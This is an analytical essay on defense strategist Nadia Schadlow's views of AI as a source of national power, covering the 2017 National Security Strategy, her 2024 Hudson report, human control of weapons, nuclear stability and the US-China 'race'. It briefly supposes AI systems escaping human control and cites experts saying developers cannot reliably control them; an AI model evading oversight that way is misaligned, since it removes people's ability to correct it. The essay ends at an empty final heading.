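# Nadia Schadlow on AI, National Power and Military Strategy

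## Schadlow's background and early writing on technology and China, 2017–2023

Nadia Schadlow is an American defense strategist who led the drafting of the 2017 US National Security Strategy and is now a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. She treats artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a source of national power in a long rivalry between the United States and China. She argues that AI will change war by letting one side turn information into decisions faster than the other, and that the US government has to adopt it much more quickly than its old computer systems and procedures allow. She presents this view most fully in a 2024 Hudson report, *Four Geopolitical Disruptions and How to Exploit Them*. Before that, AI was a minor theme in her work, which focused more on China, supply chains and the slowness of government.

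Schadlow joined the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy, in March 2017. She became deputy national security advisor for strategy in January 2018 and left that April, after John Bolton took over as national security advisor. She then went to Hudson and also became a fellow at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defense. In October 2021, after the commission had filed its final report, he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work. Schadlow serves on the project's board of advisors. The role connects her with people who had long pressed for faster adoption of AI in defense, though she may not share all of the project's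 positions.

Her official biography, the Hudson Institute's *Nadia Schadlow*, does not list AI among her topics. It lists supply chains for batteries and explosives, climate and defense policy, and the gap between strategies and the policies that should carry them out.

### The 2017 National Security Strategy

US law requires the president to send Congress a national security strategy. Trump (2017) sent this one on December 18, with a short letter that cites the National Security Act of 1947 and presents the text as the president's own guidance. Three days later Anthony Cordesman, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote in the center's *Giving the New National Security Strategy the Attention It Deserves* that Trump had reviewed and altered the document in some depth. It is therefore a government document, and nobody can safely attribute a given sentence to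 Schadlow. It is decent evidence of how she sees rivalry with China, because she later made much the same case under her own name, but it is weaker evidence of what she thought about AI in 2017, since the lines on AI could have come from any of the agencies that helped draft it.

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017) argues that Americans grew complacent after the Cold War, assuming that their power would sustain itself while other states worked patiently on plans to challenge it. For two decades, Washington had also assumed that trade and membership in international institutions would turn rivals into "benign actors and trustworthy partners". The strategy concludes that "for the most part, this premise turned out to be false". Its main example is China. It says US governments supported China's rise in the hope that the postwar order would liberalize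 the country, but China used its growing power at the expense of other countries' sovereignty.

Great power competition had therefore "returned". The phrase means long-term military, economic and technological rivalry among major states, here the United States against China and Russia. The White House called China and Russia "revisionist powers", states that want to overturn the existing international order, and listed Iran and North Korea separately as rogue states. Schadlow has since called all four revisionist. The official summary, which Erickson (2017) reprinted in *The Trump Administration's New National Security Strategy*, lists technology first among the tools that revisionist powers use, ahead of propaganda and coercion.

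The drafters argued that Americans tend to see countries as either at peace or at war, when rivals actually compete all the time. Rivals often stay just below the threshold of armed conflict and collect small gains until a new status quo exists. This argument is important for how AI enters later because, if it is right, a university laboratory, a chip factory or a database of personal records is part of the contest even in peacetime, and a government that thinks about security only in terms of armies will miss most of it.

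The drafters listed among the errors made since the 1990s the beliefs that technology could make up for smaller forces and that wars would be quick, distant and nearly bloodless. They wanted a larger military as well as a more modern one, to deter attacks by convincing adversaries that they would fail or suffer losses that outweighed any gain. The White House emphasized failure, and wanted adversaries to expect defeat and not only punishment.

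### AI, data and the innovation base in the strategy

The strategy names AI on three of its 55 pages. On page 20, AI is last in a list of eight emerging technologies that the White House promised to prioritize, after data science, encryption, gene editing and others. The next sentence singles out AI as a rapidly progressing field and gives two examples, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The strategy sets no program, budget or deadline specifically for AI.

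The passages on pages 34 and 35 concern propaganda and surveillance. The White House warned that risks to the United States would grow as competitors combined personal and commercial information with intelligence collection and with analysis by AI and machine learning. Records stolen from American companies and agencies would help competitors understand the people they wanted to influence. As an example, the drafters wrote, without giving a source, that China combined data and AI to rate citizens' loyalty to the state and used the ratings to decide who got jobs. The actions listed later in the chapter involve better messaging, credible local voices and help from media companies, and none of them uses AI or defends against it.

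Without naming AI, page 28 of the strategy also says that new advances in computing, autonomy and manufacturing were already changing how the United States fights. The strategy says much more about data than about AI. It compares data to energy, as something that would shape both prosperity and strategic position, and calls the ability to use it fundamental to economic growth, the struggle against hostile ideologies and an effective military. It says that China gathers and exploits data on an unrivaled scale, and that closed states can move faster because privacy rules do not hold them back. In response, the White House promised to protect data in storage and in transit, as well as the networks that carry it. It also promised to promote the free flow of data and an open internet across borders, but did not explain how a country could do that while keeping its data from a rival that collects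 everything it can.

The most lasting idea in these pages is the national security innovation base: the companies, laboratories, universities and people whose research and production a country's defense depends on. The White House's definition also includes the process of turning ideas into inventions and then into successful products. A new term was needed because the older one, "defense industrial base", covered mainly firms that make weapons, while the technologies inside weapons now often start in ordinary businesses and on campuses. A rival could steal technologies from these places, and the White House put the value of theft by China and similar competitors at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A rival could also acquire them legally, through investments, research partnerships and access to experts and chip foundries. The drafters claimed that part of China's military modernization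 came from its access to the American innovation economy, including the best universities.

The White House wanted Congress to strengthen the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, and it wanted counterintelligence and law enforcement to make intellectual property theft a high priority. It would also consider restrictions on science and engineering students from designated countries, while acknowledging that the United States needed to recruit the most advanced technical workforce.

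The other requests were meant to make government a better customer and employer. Agencies should hire technical staff quickly, at competitive salaries and with faster security clearances, and let people move in and out of public service. The Pentagon should partner with private firms, buy commercial products where those were adequate, and build systems that were easy to upgrade. Research agencies should give up an "archaic" process and reward rapid fielding and risk taking. These requests applied to technology in general, but they are the most relevant to Schadlow's later advice about AI.

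On July 20, 2017, five months before the strategy came out, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). The White House did not mention this plan in the strategy, where its only concrete example of Chinese AI was the rating of citizens. *Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI* (2018), in the trade publication C4ISRNET, reported that AI had officially become a national priority but that nobody could yet tell how the administration meant to advance it. That seems a fair reading, since the strategy gave a reason to care about AI and a set of general reforms but did not connect the two.

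### Writing under Schadlow's own name

After leaving government, Schadlow restated the strategy's central claim in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The End of American Illusion*. She argued that since the Cold War, most US policymakers had seen the world as they wished it were. They expected countries to converge on liberal democracy and thereby produce a stable order, a hope she traced from George H. W. Bush's "new world order" to Bill Clinton's 1996 strategy of engagement and enlargement. Instead, she wrote, rivalries had persisted, and economic interdependence had created inequalities and vulnerabilities that few had predicted. She called for new assumptions, with different policies and tools to match, whoever won the coming presidential election.

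In the essay, Schadlow also defends Trump, crediting him with long-overdue corrections, though a reader may accept her diagnosis without giving him that credit. Technology is a small part of her argument. She wrote that digital technologies had raised productivity but had also eroded the US military's advantages and created problems for democratic societies. She was referring to computing and networks in general and did not give AI a separate role.

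Her articles with Anthony Vinci, a former intelligence official at the Center for a New American Security, are more practical. In *Time for the US to declare independence from China*, published in the Washington Examiner on April 5, 2020, in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic, they argued that the United States could no longer make enough of the basic goods it needed to fight the virus. They wrote that it depended on China for masks, ventilators and essential medicines, and that China was threatening shortages and using such trade for political gain in Italy and elsewhere. Security officials had worried for years about the same dependence in military components and rare earth minerals. Schadlow and Vinci's argument concerned physical goods rather than AI, and they wanted the government to pioneer a new approach to manufacturing, as it had during the Cold War.

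Schadlow and Vinci applied the argument to semiconductors in *Intel's Woes Offer an Opportunity for Resilience* (January 26, 2021). Intel was then the only US-based company that both designed and manufactured leading-edge logic chips at home, and a hedge fund had warned that it was in trouble. Its main competitors were in East Asia, where an adversary could cut the supply lines in a war. China had put nearly $150 billion into its own chip industry since 2014. The two granted that economists are right to be skeptical of industrial policy, since markets usually allocate capital better than governments do, but they argued that chips deserve the same exception Americans already make for weapons. Americans pay more for a fighter jet from a domestic factory to be sure of having it in a conflict.

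They wanted Congress to appropriate the money for chip manufacturing that it had authorized in the 2021 defense bill, and the Pentagon to accept Intel's offer to build a commercial foundry together. The foundry would cost $10 billion to $15 billion, which they put at a little over one percent of the defense budget spread over several years. They were less enthusiastic about the factory that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC planned in Arizona. They wrote that its staff should be American citizens, so that the know-how would stay in the country, and that its chips risked being a generation behind those from Taiwan by the time it opened. They ended by calling for protection of the "national security innovation base", a phrase from the 2017 strategy. Schadlow now co-chairs a Hudson commission with that phrase in its name.

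Schadlow and Vinci did not mention AI in the Intel article. That is a little surprising in hindsight, because large AI models run on advanced chips, and US policy toward Chinese AI has since relied heavily on restricting access to those chips. They argued that chips were important as an input to everything from phones to satellites, though the policy they recommended would have helped American AI too.

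*'Web3' Is on the Way. Authoritarians Should Be Worried*, which Schadlow and Vinci wrote for the Washington Post, mentions AI in one sentence. It seems to be the latest of their three joint pieces, judging by the order in *Dr. Nadia Schadlow*, a profile from Vinci's think tank, CNAS. "Web3" is a proposed version of the internet without central platforms. Users would hold their own data, and their transactions would run on a blockchain, a record shared across many computers. Schadlow and Vinci thought this would favor democracies because authoritarian states cannot tolerate private life and a decentralized network is harder to censor. They also argued that the present internet lets China sweep up data "to power its political and military artificial intelligence systems", and that users who controlled their own data would cut off part of the supply. They admitted that police and intelligence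 agencies would lose some of their tools as well, but still thought the United States should adapt to Web3, invest in it and promote it.

The reasoning follows directly from the 2017 strategy: AI depends on data, AI strengthens the state, and closed societies collect more data. The proposal to change the network instead of guarding it is new, but it is the least convincing part of the article. Many blockchains are public ledgers that anyone can read, so removing the central database does not by itself make a system private. China can also block services that it cannot control. The premise about data also holds better for some kinds of AI than for others. Personal records are useful for surveillance and for targeting propaganda, but the large language models that came to dominate the field were trained mostly on text that was already public, and computing power was the scarcer input for them.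 The Intel article addressed this more important bottleneck but did not connect it to AI.

Schadlow also wrote about speed in these years. In *The Forgotten Element of Strategy*, an essay for The Atlantic, she argued that American strategies usually fall short because the people who write them leave out time. Governments set objectives, and then tasks that the country once finished quickly drag on for years. A plan needs a deadline for its results, or they will come too late to matter. The 2017 strategy is open to the same criticism, because it called for rapid fielding but set no deadlines.

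## The 2024 report on how AI changes war and national power

Schadlow addressed the Hudson Institute's *Four Geopolitical Disruptions and How to Exploit Them* to whoever would win the November 2024 presidential election. She discusses the treaty that Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed in June 2024, so she finished the report after that. It probably came out that summer, because a Hudson newsletter, *Great Power Competition and the Rising Axis* (2024), linked to a text on "future geopolitical disruptions" on September 18. In another Hudson newsletter, *Defeating the Rising Axis*, the editors credit the report to Schadlow, so it is firmer evidence of her views than the 2017 strategy.

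The disruptions are fault lines in the post-Cold War order. One is the growing cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Another is what Schadlow calls "energy sobriety", the acceptance that economies need cheap and reliable power and that fossil fuels will supply much of it until something like fusion is ready. The third is "trade realism", which means giving up the belief that free trade always serves the United States and asking for reciprocity instead. The last is AI, which she thinks "could be the most disruptive development of all".

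Her stated reason is that AI will affect individuals, societies, economies and political systems in ways no one can foresee. This is a weak reason, because a development can be unpredictable without being large. She later gives a better one, which is that AI also affects the other three disruptions. She writes that predicting the effects of AI is impossible, but then makes a series of predictions, most of them using the word "will". A charitable reading is that she thinks the direction of change is fairly clear, but not its size or timing.

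Schadlow sees AI as an opportunity for America rather than a threat. She wants the country to counter the authoritarian axis and take advantage of the other three disruptions, including AI.

### AI and the other three disruptions

Schadlow expects the authoritarian states to use AI for military and political advantage. She gives no examples in the passage on AI. Elsewhere, she links China's progress in AI to its fusion of civilian and military research, and argues that globalization helped make China rich enough to challenge the United States.

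Schadlow's more original point is that allies will have to integrate their "digital fires", meaning their ability to find and attack targets through software and shared data. Allied forces use different devices and operating systems, and they already have trouble communicating. Fighting together could become harder as the United States comes to rely on what Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, calls "algorithmic warfare". An ally with many tanks would still contribute less in a fast war if its sensors could not send data to an American targeting system.

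This complicates her wider strategy, in which allies are one of America's main strengths. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay published in autumn 2024 and summarized in the Hudson Institute's *How America Can Regain Its Edge in Great Power Competition* (2024), she argued for "overmatch", a clear margin of superiority over the axis that includes having more and better friends than one's adversaries. AI could widen America's margin in weapons but narrow its margin in alliances if allies don't modernize at a similar pace.

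The earlier Web3 article by Schadlow and Vinci treated large collections of data as a resource for Chinese AI. Schadlow still thinks that states with a lot of data and computing power could dominate. But she adds that developers are building smaller, more efficient models that need less data, and that weaker actors may use these to disrupt world affairs. Both could happen at once, with a few states holding the strongest systems while slightly older capabilities spread widely. In that case, an American lead over China would do little to protect the United States from a small state or an armed group.

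AI is a trade policy issue because it has both commercial and military uses. The usual argument for free trade assumes that a government can leave most goods to the market and control only a short list of weapons. That list is hard to draw up when a model that helps a company plan deliveries may also help an army plan them. Schadlow therefore expects states to try to manage AI and the technologies it depends on, although she does not specify what they should restrict.

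The link with energy is the most concrete. Schadlow cites a forecast that data centers worldwide will need 160 percent more power by 2030. Utilities in Arizona worried that they would run out of transmission capacity by the end of the decade without major upgrades. Northern Virginia would need the output of several large nuclear reactors to power its planned data centers, many of which were already under construction. Dominion Energy, a utility there that had pledged to become carbon neutral by 2050, was planning a new gas plant to help meet the demand.

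The forecast 160 percent increase applies only to data centers, which use a few percent of the world's electricity, so it does not mean that total demand will more than double. Schadlow's examples suggest that the strain falls mostly on the places where companies build data centers. They support her claim that AI needs a lot of reliable power soon, but they do not show where that power should come from. She wants a mix that includes gas, nuclear power and renewables, and notes that AI will affect how quickly companies can develop new energy sources. If electricity limits how much computing a country can run, countries competing in AI need power lines as well as chips.

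### Weapons, planning and strategy

Schadlow divides AI's effects on war by level. At the tactical level, which covers weapons and the units using them, she expects AI to make weapons more precise, lethal and autonomous. The armed services were already experimenting with autonomy in systems ranging from drones to jet fighters. She adds that around 70 percent of programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, already used some type of AI, machine learning or autonomy.

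That figure counts programs regardless of their budgets, and includes any program with "some type" of any of the three technologies. DARPA does research and does not equip the forces, so the figure is evidence of what the Pentagon was exploring in 2024 but little evidence of what equipment soldiers had.

At the operational level, where commanders plan campaigns, Schadlow expects faster and more accurate wargaming and analysis. The main gain is what she calls "decision superiority", or elsewhere "decision advantage", which she defines as the ability to distill massive amounts of information into something commanders can use. A headquarters may receive drone video, intercepted messages and supply reports faster than its staff can read them. If software can pick out what matters, the commander can act before the information is out of date, which gives an advantage over an enemy who takes longer.

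She adds that AI will help America's adversaries adapt faster too. This matters because an advantage in speed is relative. If both sides halve the time they take to decide, neither gains on the other, and both have less time to notice a mistake. Decision advantage therefore goes to whoever adopts the technology sooner or uses it better, which is why so much of her advice is about slow government.

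Her definition also has a gap, because distilling information is not the same as deciding well. A short, confident summary can be wrong, and Schadlow doesn't say how a commander would know.

She writes only one sentence about the strategic level, predicting that AI will speed up events and "will likely impact strategic stability". Strategic stability is the condition in which rival powers, above all nuclear ones, have little incentive to strike first or escalate. She does not say whether AI will strengthen or weaken it, or how. In her conclusion, she expects AI to help the American military stay the best in the world, able to maintain deterrence and to win if deterrence fails.

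### Can a person stay in the loop?

Schadlow expects that as weapons become faster and more autonomous, it will be "harder, if not impossible" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve a machine's action before it happens. She does not explain why, but her reasoning is fairly easy to infer from the rest of the Hudson Institute report. AI shortens the time available to act. A person takes seconds or minutes to read a screen and give permission, and an enemy that has dropped this step can fire first. Each side then has a reason to remove the person, even if both would prefer to keep one.

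This is a forecast. Schadlow does not recommend that the United States hand over such decisions, or say where it should refuse to. The omission weakens the claim, because the pressure to hand them over varies so much by task. Navies have long had ship defenses that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, since a crew may have only seconds to react, and "impossible" is about right for cases like this. It is too strong for choosing which city to attack or whether to use a nuclear weapon, because a person can still make those decisions if a government accepts the delay.

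According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), the United States, China, Britain and France have stated that they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, after Schadlow's report, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Outsiders would find these statements of intent hard to verify, and Russia is not among the four countries. The statements also don't cover conventional weapons, where Schadlow's argument is strongest. Still, they are evidence that states can treat human control as a choice even while they compete.

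Keeping a person in the loop may not be enough, however. Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, describes automation bias, in which people trust a machine so much that they stop looking for its errors. His main example is from 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alert to be a malfunction and reported it as one. Oko did not use machine learning, but a future officer with a more impressive machine might be less willing to overrule it.

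Schadlow considers only one way humans could lose control, which is that decisions happen too fast for them to take part. They can also lose control by trusting the software too much and approving whatever it proposes, even when they have plenty of time. This second danger applies directly to decision advantage, which depends on commanders trusting what the software has distilled for them.

### Deterrence and nuclear stability

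Horowitz asks how AI would affect strategic stability, a question Schadlow leaves open. He warns that nobody can yet answer it from experience, because militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems. He instead offers a theory about when militaries will take dangerous risks.

The theory depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. A government that expects enough of its missiles or submarines to survive can wait for a person to check a warning, but one that fears losing its whole arsenal in a first strike has a reason to detect attacks sooner and automate more of its response. Horowitz therefore expects states with more confidence in their second strike to be less likely to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed.

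The Soviet system Perimeter shows the temptation, although it did not use AI. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike the United States.

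An AI early-warning system would be hard to train, because engineers normally use many real examples and there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks. They would have to use simulations, which may miss the unusual features of a real crisis. An adversary might also hack the system or feed it false signals. If a government trusted the system enough to cut the number of watch officers, there might be no one left to catch its errors.

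Horowitz does not think that AI must make matters worse, because militaries are often conservative about new tools and awareness of the risks could make them more careful. He also expects the danger to change over time, since people may overestimate a technology at first and later underestimate it and use it too little. Matching trust to actual performance is a more useful standard than speed or caution alone.

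Horowitz's theory casts doubt on Schadlow's hope that American superiority in AI will maintain deterrence. That superiority may well deter a conventional war by convincing China that an invasion of Taiwan would fail. But if the same lead in sensors and analysis helped the United States find the missile launchers and submarines that China relies on to retaliate, China would have less confidence in its second strike and, on Horowitz's account, more reason to automate. The United States could become stronger and still be in more danger from a false alarm. Schadlow does not consider this possibility, which is the biggest gap in her military argument.

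As remedies, Horowitz suggests confidence-building measures, which rivals used during the Cold War to avoid a war that neither wanted. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. He also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the one for incidents at sea. Under it, countries would share information about the systems they deploy. Schadlow is wary of conventions that would limit AI development while adversaries remain unchecked, but her objection does not obviously apply to this agreement, which would not limit development.

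### Work, understanding and catastrophe

Schadlow discusses society more briefly, citing estimates that AI could automate 30 percent of the hours Americans work within a few years and affect up to 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies. AI may make workers in affected jobs more productive instead of replacing them, and she expects both gains and reduced hiring. Generative AI will probably change white-collar work, whereas earlier automation mostly affected blue-collar workers. She also expects AI to speed up most sciences, including some that matter for security. Her example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The company was limiting downloads of it because of possible biosecurity risks.

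Schadlow takes a more philosophical worry from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who wrote about AI in his last years. Kissinger feared that AI would give people answers without the reasoning behind them, producing "human knowledge but not human understanding". Schadlow lists this among AI's effects on human beings and does not connect it with war. It applies to war too, because a general who receives a recommendation without reasons has no good way to question it.

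The AI section opens with warnings from two developers, whom Schadlow does not name in the main text. One is "a former engineer at OpenAI" who predicted superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by the end of the decade. The description and wording fit Leopold Aschenbrenner, who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The other, "a founder of DeepMind", thought that this generation of technology could eventually lead humanity to catastrophe or dystopia. He is very probably Mustafa Suleyman, who made that argument in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. Schadlow adds that both believed policy could change some of these outcomes.

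She does not say how likely she thinks catastrophe is, or how an AI system might escape control. Later she cites a warning from hundreds of experts that not even the creators of these systems can "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. She responds that inventors have rarely foreseen the consequences of their inventions, and that the speed of change is new. She thus treats a warning about control as one about adaptation, which calls for a different response. A government that adapts quickly to AI may still be unable to control it, and quick adoption could make the problem worse.

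Schadlow is most concerned about a geopolitical catastrophe in which the United States loses its lead and authoritarian states benefit. She finds it "highly questionable" whether Washington should play the central role in managing the safety of superintelligence, and thinks the government is far from able to do so. Aschenbrenner drew nearly the opposite conclusion in his essays. He expected the government to take over the development of superintelligence, because he thought no startup could handle it.

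## The 2024 report on what the US government should do about AI

Schadlow ends the AI section of the Hudson Institute report with five recommendations for the next president. The White House should help the government keep up with AI, replace old computer systems instead of patching them, find out which industries and inputs AI will affect, shape its effects on the balance between countries, and prepare for when AI gives some countries a decision advantage. She offers these as examples and focuses mostly on how government works. She does not propose a budget, an agency or a required test for AI models.

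### Speed and old computers

Schadlow expects the government to always lag behind the changes AI causes. She wants new kinds of organizations and more decentralized decision-making, because officials who wait weeks for information will give adversaries time. This makes sense for many decisions, since the people closest to a problem usually learn of it first and each layer of approval adds delay. But she doesn't say which decisions should be made at lower levels, or who would be accountable for bad ones. The choice of decisions matters because an officer who mistakes an accident for an attack may start a war, whereas an office that picks the wrong software can replace it the next year.

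In the same passage she mentions that AI models have shown "emergent behaviors" that scientists could not predict. That is a reason to keep some decisions centralized, since someone who sees reports from fifty offices may easily recognize a fault that one office would mistake for a local oddity.

She next criticizes "Band-Aid solutions", the habit of making marginal upgrades to old systems. She blames sunk costs and entrenched bureaucracies, and says that patching leaves security holes and keeps the government from getting the full benefit of new technology. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT and cybersecurity, and she writes that about 80 percent of it goes to operating and maintaining legacy systems, which are old systems kept because replacing them is costly or difficult. That leaves roughly $20 billion for everything else, including new technology.

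The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses nearly the same numbers, but in GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) the 80 percent covers the upkeep of all existing IT, of which legacy systems are only a part. A government that replaced every old machine would still have to pay to run the new ones, so the figure is weaker evidence of decay than Schadlow suggests. Her point about how little money is left for new systems still holds. GAO reported the same proportions in July 2026 in GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026).

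Individual systems provide better evidence for her argument. She cites ten critical systems, eight to 51 years old, that GAO singled out in 2019. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of them. GAO's new list that year had 11 systems, 23 to 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages and seven had known security vulnerabilities. The oldest, a Pentagon system, had also been on the 2019 list, and the Pentagon still had no plan to modernize it.

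Replacing such systems has been slow and uncertain. Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to pay for it, and by June 2025 the fund's managers had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects, or some $150 million a year. Twenty-four of the projects were expected to save a total of $1.06 billion but had saved only $13.5 million. GAO was not alarmed, because most of the savings were due in 2027 or later and many other projects were meant to improve security, not save money. But four of the six finished projects whose savings GAO could check had missed their targets or were going to. The fund's authority to make new investments was due to expire at the end of September 2026.

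Schadlow's account of the problem is therefore more convincing than her solution. Wholesale change can fail expensively. GAO warned that agencies were modernizing seven of the 11 systems without complete plans, which made delays, cost overruns and failure more likely.

### Industries and inputs

Schadlow also wants the White House to work out which industries generative AI will change most, how soon, and what they will need, including energy, good data, people and a favorable regulatory climate. Later experience supports much of that list. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a technology official in the Obama White House, said that new power sources wait a long time to connect to the American grid. Companies were on course to finish far fewer data centers than they had announced, in large part because of permits. Edelman also named talent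 first among the reasons to bet on the United States for innovation.

Her list omits chips, which is odd because she had written about Intel's factories. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, estimated that about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power was in the United States or run by American companies, against about 15 percent for China. He put the American lead at around six months in models and several years in chips, so an assessment that left chips out would miss America's biggest advantage.

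### Rules and treaties

In the advice on geopolitics, Schadlow mostly asks whether governments can and should regulate AI, and whether rules would slow innovation and make democracies lose their advantage. She does not answer these questions. She counts ten active AI bills in California alone, besides efforts in Washington, China, the European Union and the United Nations, and finds them almost as complex as the technology. She adds that many experts doubt that rules can keep up, while others would rather "contain" the key technologies. Her questions are one-sided, though, because she asks about the possible harms of regulation but never about those of going without it.

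China's example counts against assuming that a country that regulates AI will fall behind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for almost two decades, argues that China regulates AI more tightly than either the United States or Europe. Developers need a certificate before they release a model, and regulators had checked more than 700 models when he spoke. Labs are also liable for harm their models cause. Graylin thinks this has not slowed them much, though nobody knows how fast they would have moved without the rules. The checks also cover political messaging, which a democracy could hardly copy.

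Schadlow is firmer about international agreements, and warns against conventions that limit AI development if America's adversaries remain unchecked. She writes that Washington should stop treating multilateralism as an end in itself and be willing to act at once on its own interests, and that if it gives up security for "global comity", it will get neither. She expects the United Nations to struggle to punish members of the authoritarian axis, because they shield one another. She prefers regional arrangements and coalitions of the willing. An October 2024 Hudson Institute newsletter that referred readers to her *Foreign Affairs* essay likewise favored bilateral dealings and small coalitions over "sprawling multilateral processes".

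Schadlow might still accept a convention that verifiably bound China, depending on what "unchecked" means. A treaty is possible in principle if she wants equal limits on both sides, but almost none could qualify if she wants the United States to contain China's power before it signs anything.

### Preparing for faster decisions

Her last recommendation is to prepare for decision advantages. She expects these to have strategic as well as operational consequences, because AI compresses timelines "so dramatically", but she doesn't say how to prepare.

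Edelman's experience with cybersecurity is a useful check on this. About 15 years earlier, people had predicted that cyberattacks would force governments to make every decision at "network speed". In practice, the United States could still choose when and how to respond, and often did so outside cyberspace. Edelman thinks AI will put more pressure on leaders than cyber did. He describes the danger of an incident, such as a downed plane, in which nobody can explain what an AI system did and there is too little time to talk. If he is right, preparing for decision advantages has to include ways to slow a crisis down, but Schadlow's advice is all about going faster.

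### The Manhattan Project as a model

Schadlow opens the report with Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning Franklin Roosevelt about an atomic bomb, and closes it with Roosevelt's response. Within two months, the president had set up a group of experts to study uranium, the first step toward the Manhattan Project. She writes that America needs that courage again.

The Manhattan Project is a strange model for someone who doubts that the government should lead on the safety of superintelligence. It was a secret government program under the Army, whose officers were responsible for its dangers as well as its results. The two views are easier to reconcile if Schadlow admires Roosevelt's speed and not his organization. At the least, she says, policymakers should create incentives to overcome bureaucracy and good conditions for adopting AI, which would leave most of the building to companies. But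 then she needs to explain who should manage the safety problems. If companies should, the job would fall to those under the most commercial pressure to hurry.

The history is also a mixed lesson in speed. The uranium committee began with a grant of $6,000, and the Army did not take over the work until 1942. Americans also feared a German bomb that turned out to be far from ready.

Schadlow's certainty that the United States must stay ahead is also in tension with her view that the effects of AI are impossible to predict. The two can fit together, because a lead may be worth having in most possible futures, since it lets a country respond to surprises from a stronger position. But this assumes that the main dangers come from rivals. If the danger is that people build systems faster than they learn to control them, a lead helps only a country that is willing to give up some of it to proceed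 more carefully. It is also hard to know which lead to seek when nobody knows whether better models, more chips or wider use will matter most.

### Is there a race to win?

Many American officials describe AI as a race. According to *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited the need "to win the AI race" in May 2025 to justify exporting advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Others cite the same race as a reason to keep such chips from China, so the slogan does very little to settle who should get them. Schadlow's language of competition and leadership is milder, but some of this criticism applies to her too.

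One objection is that the United States and China want different things. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says American labs are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do basically any mental work a person can. China's government mainly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals and public services. Chan expects the United States to stay ahead in software and China to innovate faster in robotics, where it has the largest supply chain and the most factories to learn from.

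Graylin's best evidence is that China declined to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which he thinks are about twice as good as Huawei's, in order to protect a market for its own chipmakers. A country trying to reach AGI as soon as possible would have bought them, so the refusal is evidence against a short race. It is weaker evidence against a long one, because a country preparing for decades of rivalry might well refuse the chips.

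The AI race may also have no definite end. Edelman doesn't expect an announcement that AGI has arrived, and thinks what matters is how widely a country can spread AI through its economy. Kahl distinguishes the race to build the most advanced AI from contests over using AI in the economy, influencing other countries' AI, and adopting it in governments and militaries. He adds a race to the bottom on safety, which he thinks the US and China should both avoid. He says people in Washington agree that the US must compete with China, but not on how the competition should end.

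The critics also worry that talk of an AI race hides risks the two countries share. Kahl argues that China doesn't want terrorists to use AI to make pathogens or AI systems to escape human control, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox. Graylin suggests hotlines so that neither government mistakes a terrorist attack for an attack by the other. He also proposes that the two countries warn each other about security holes in their banks and power grids, and program the machines that synthesize biological material to block dangerous sequences.

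The best reply from Schadlow's premises, though she doesn't make it in the report, would start from the 2017 strategy's claim that rivals compete all the time, in peace as well as in war. Such a contest needs neither a finish line nor a common goal. If China puts AI to use throughout its factories and army while American labs pursue AGI, it can gain ground without entering the race that Americans think they are running. That would make adoption more urgent, and most of Schadlow's advice is about adoption. She and the critics agree more on this point than their different terms suggest.

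Kahl supports talks with China, but he adds that inspectors would struggle to verify limits on AI because it is in everything, whereas they can count bombers on a runway. He also argues that falling behind could be catastrophic, because the United States and China might go to war if deterrence over Taiwan failed. He thinks drones and AI tools have favored defenders in Ukraine and could help make an invasion of Taiwan impossible. Even Chan, who rejects framing AI as a race, wants the United States to keep a lead in narrow areas such as cyber capabilities.

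This is a strong argument against a treaty that would slow AI down, but it has little force against hotlines and shared warnings, which would not require either country to give up its lead. These measures could still fail because of how China bargains. Kahl's impression is that China treated talks on AI as a favor and wanted something in return, such as an end to export controls. But the two governments did reach their 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons.

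### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

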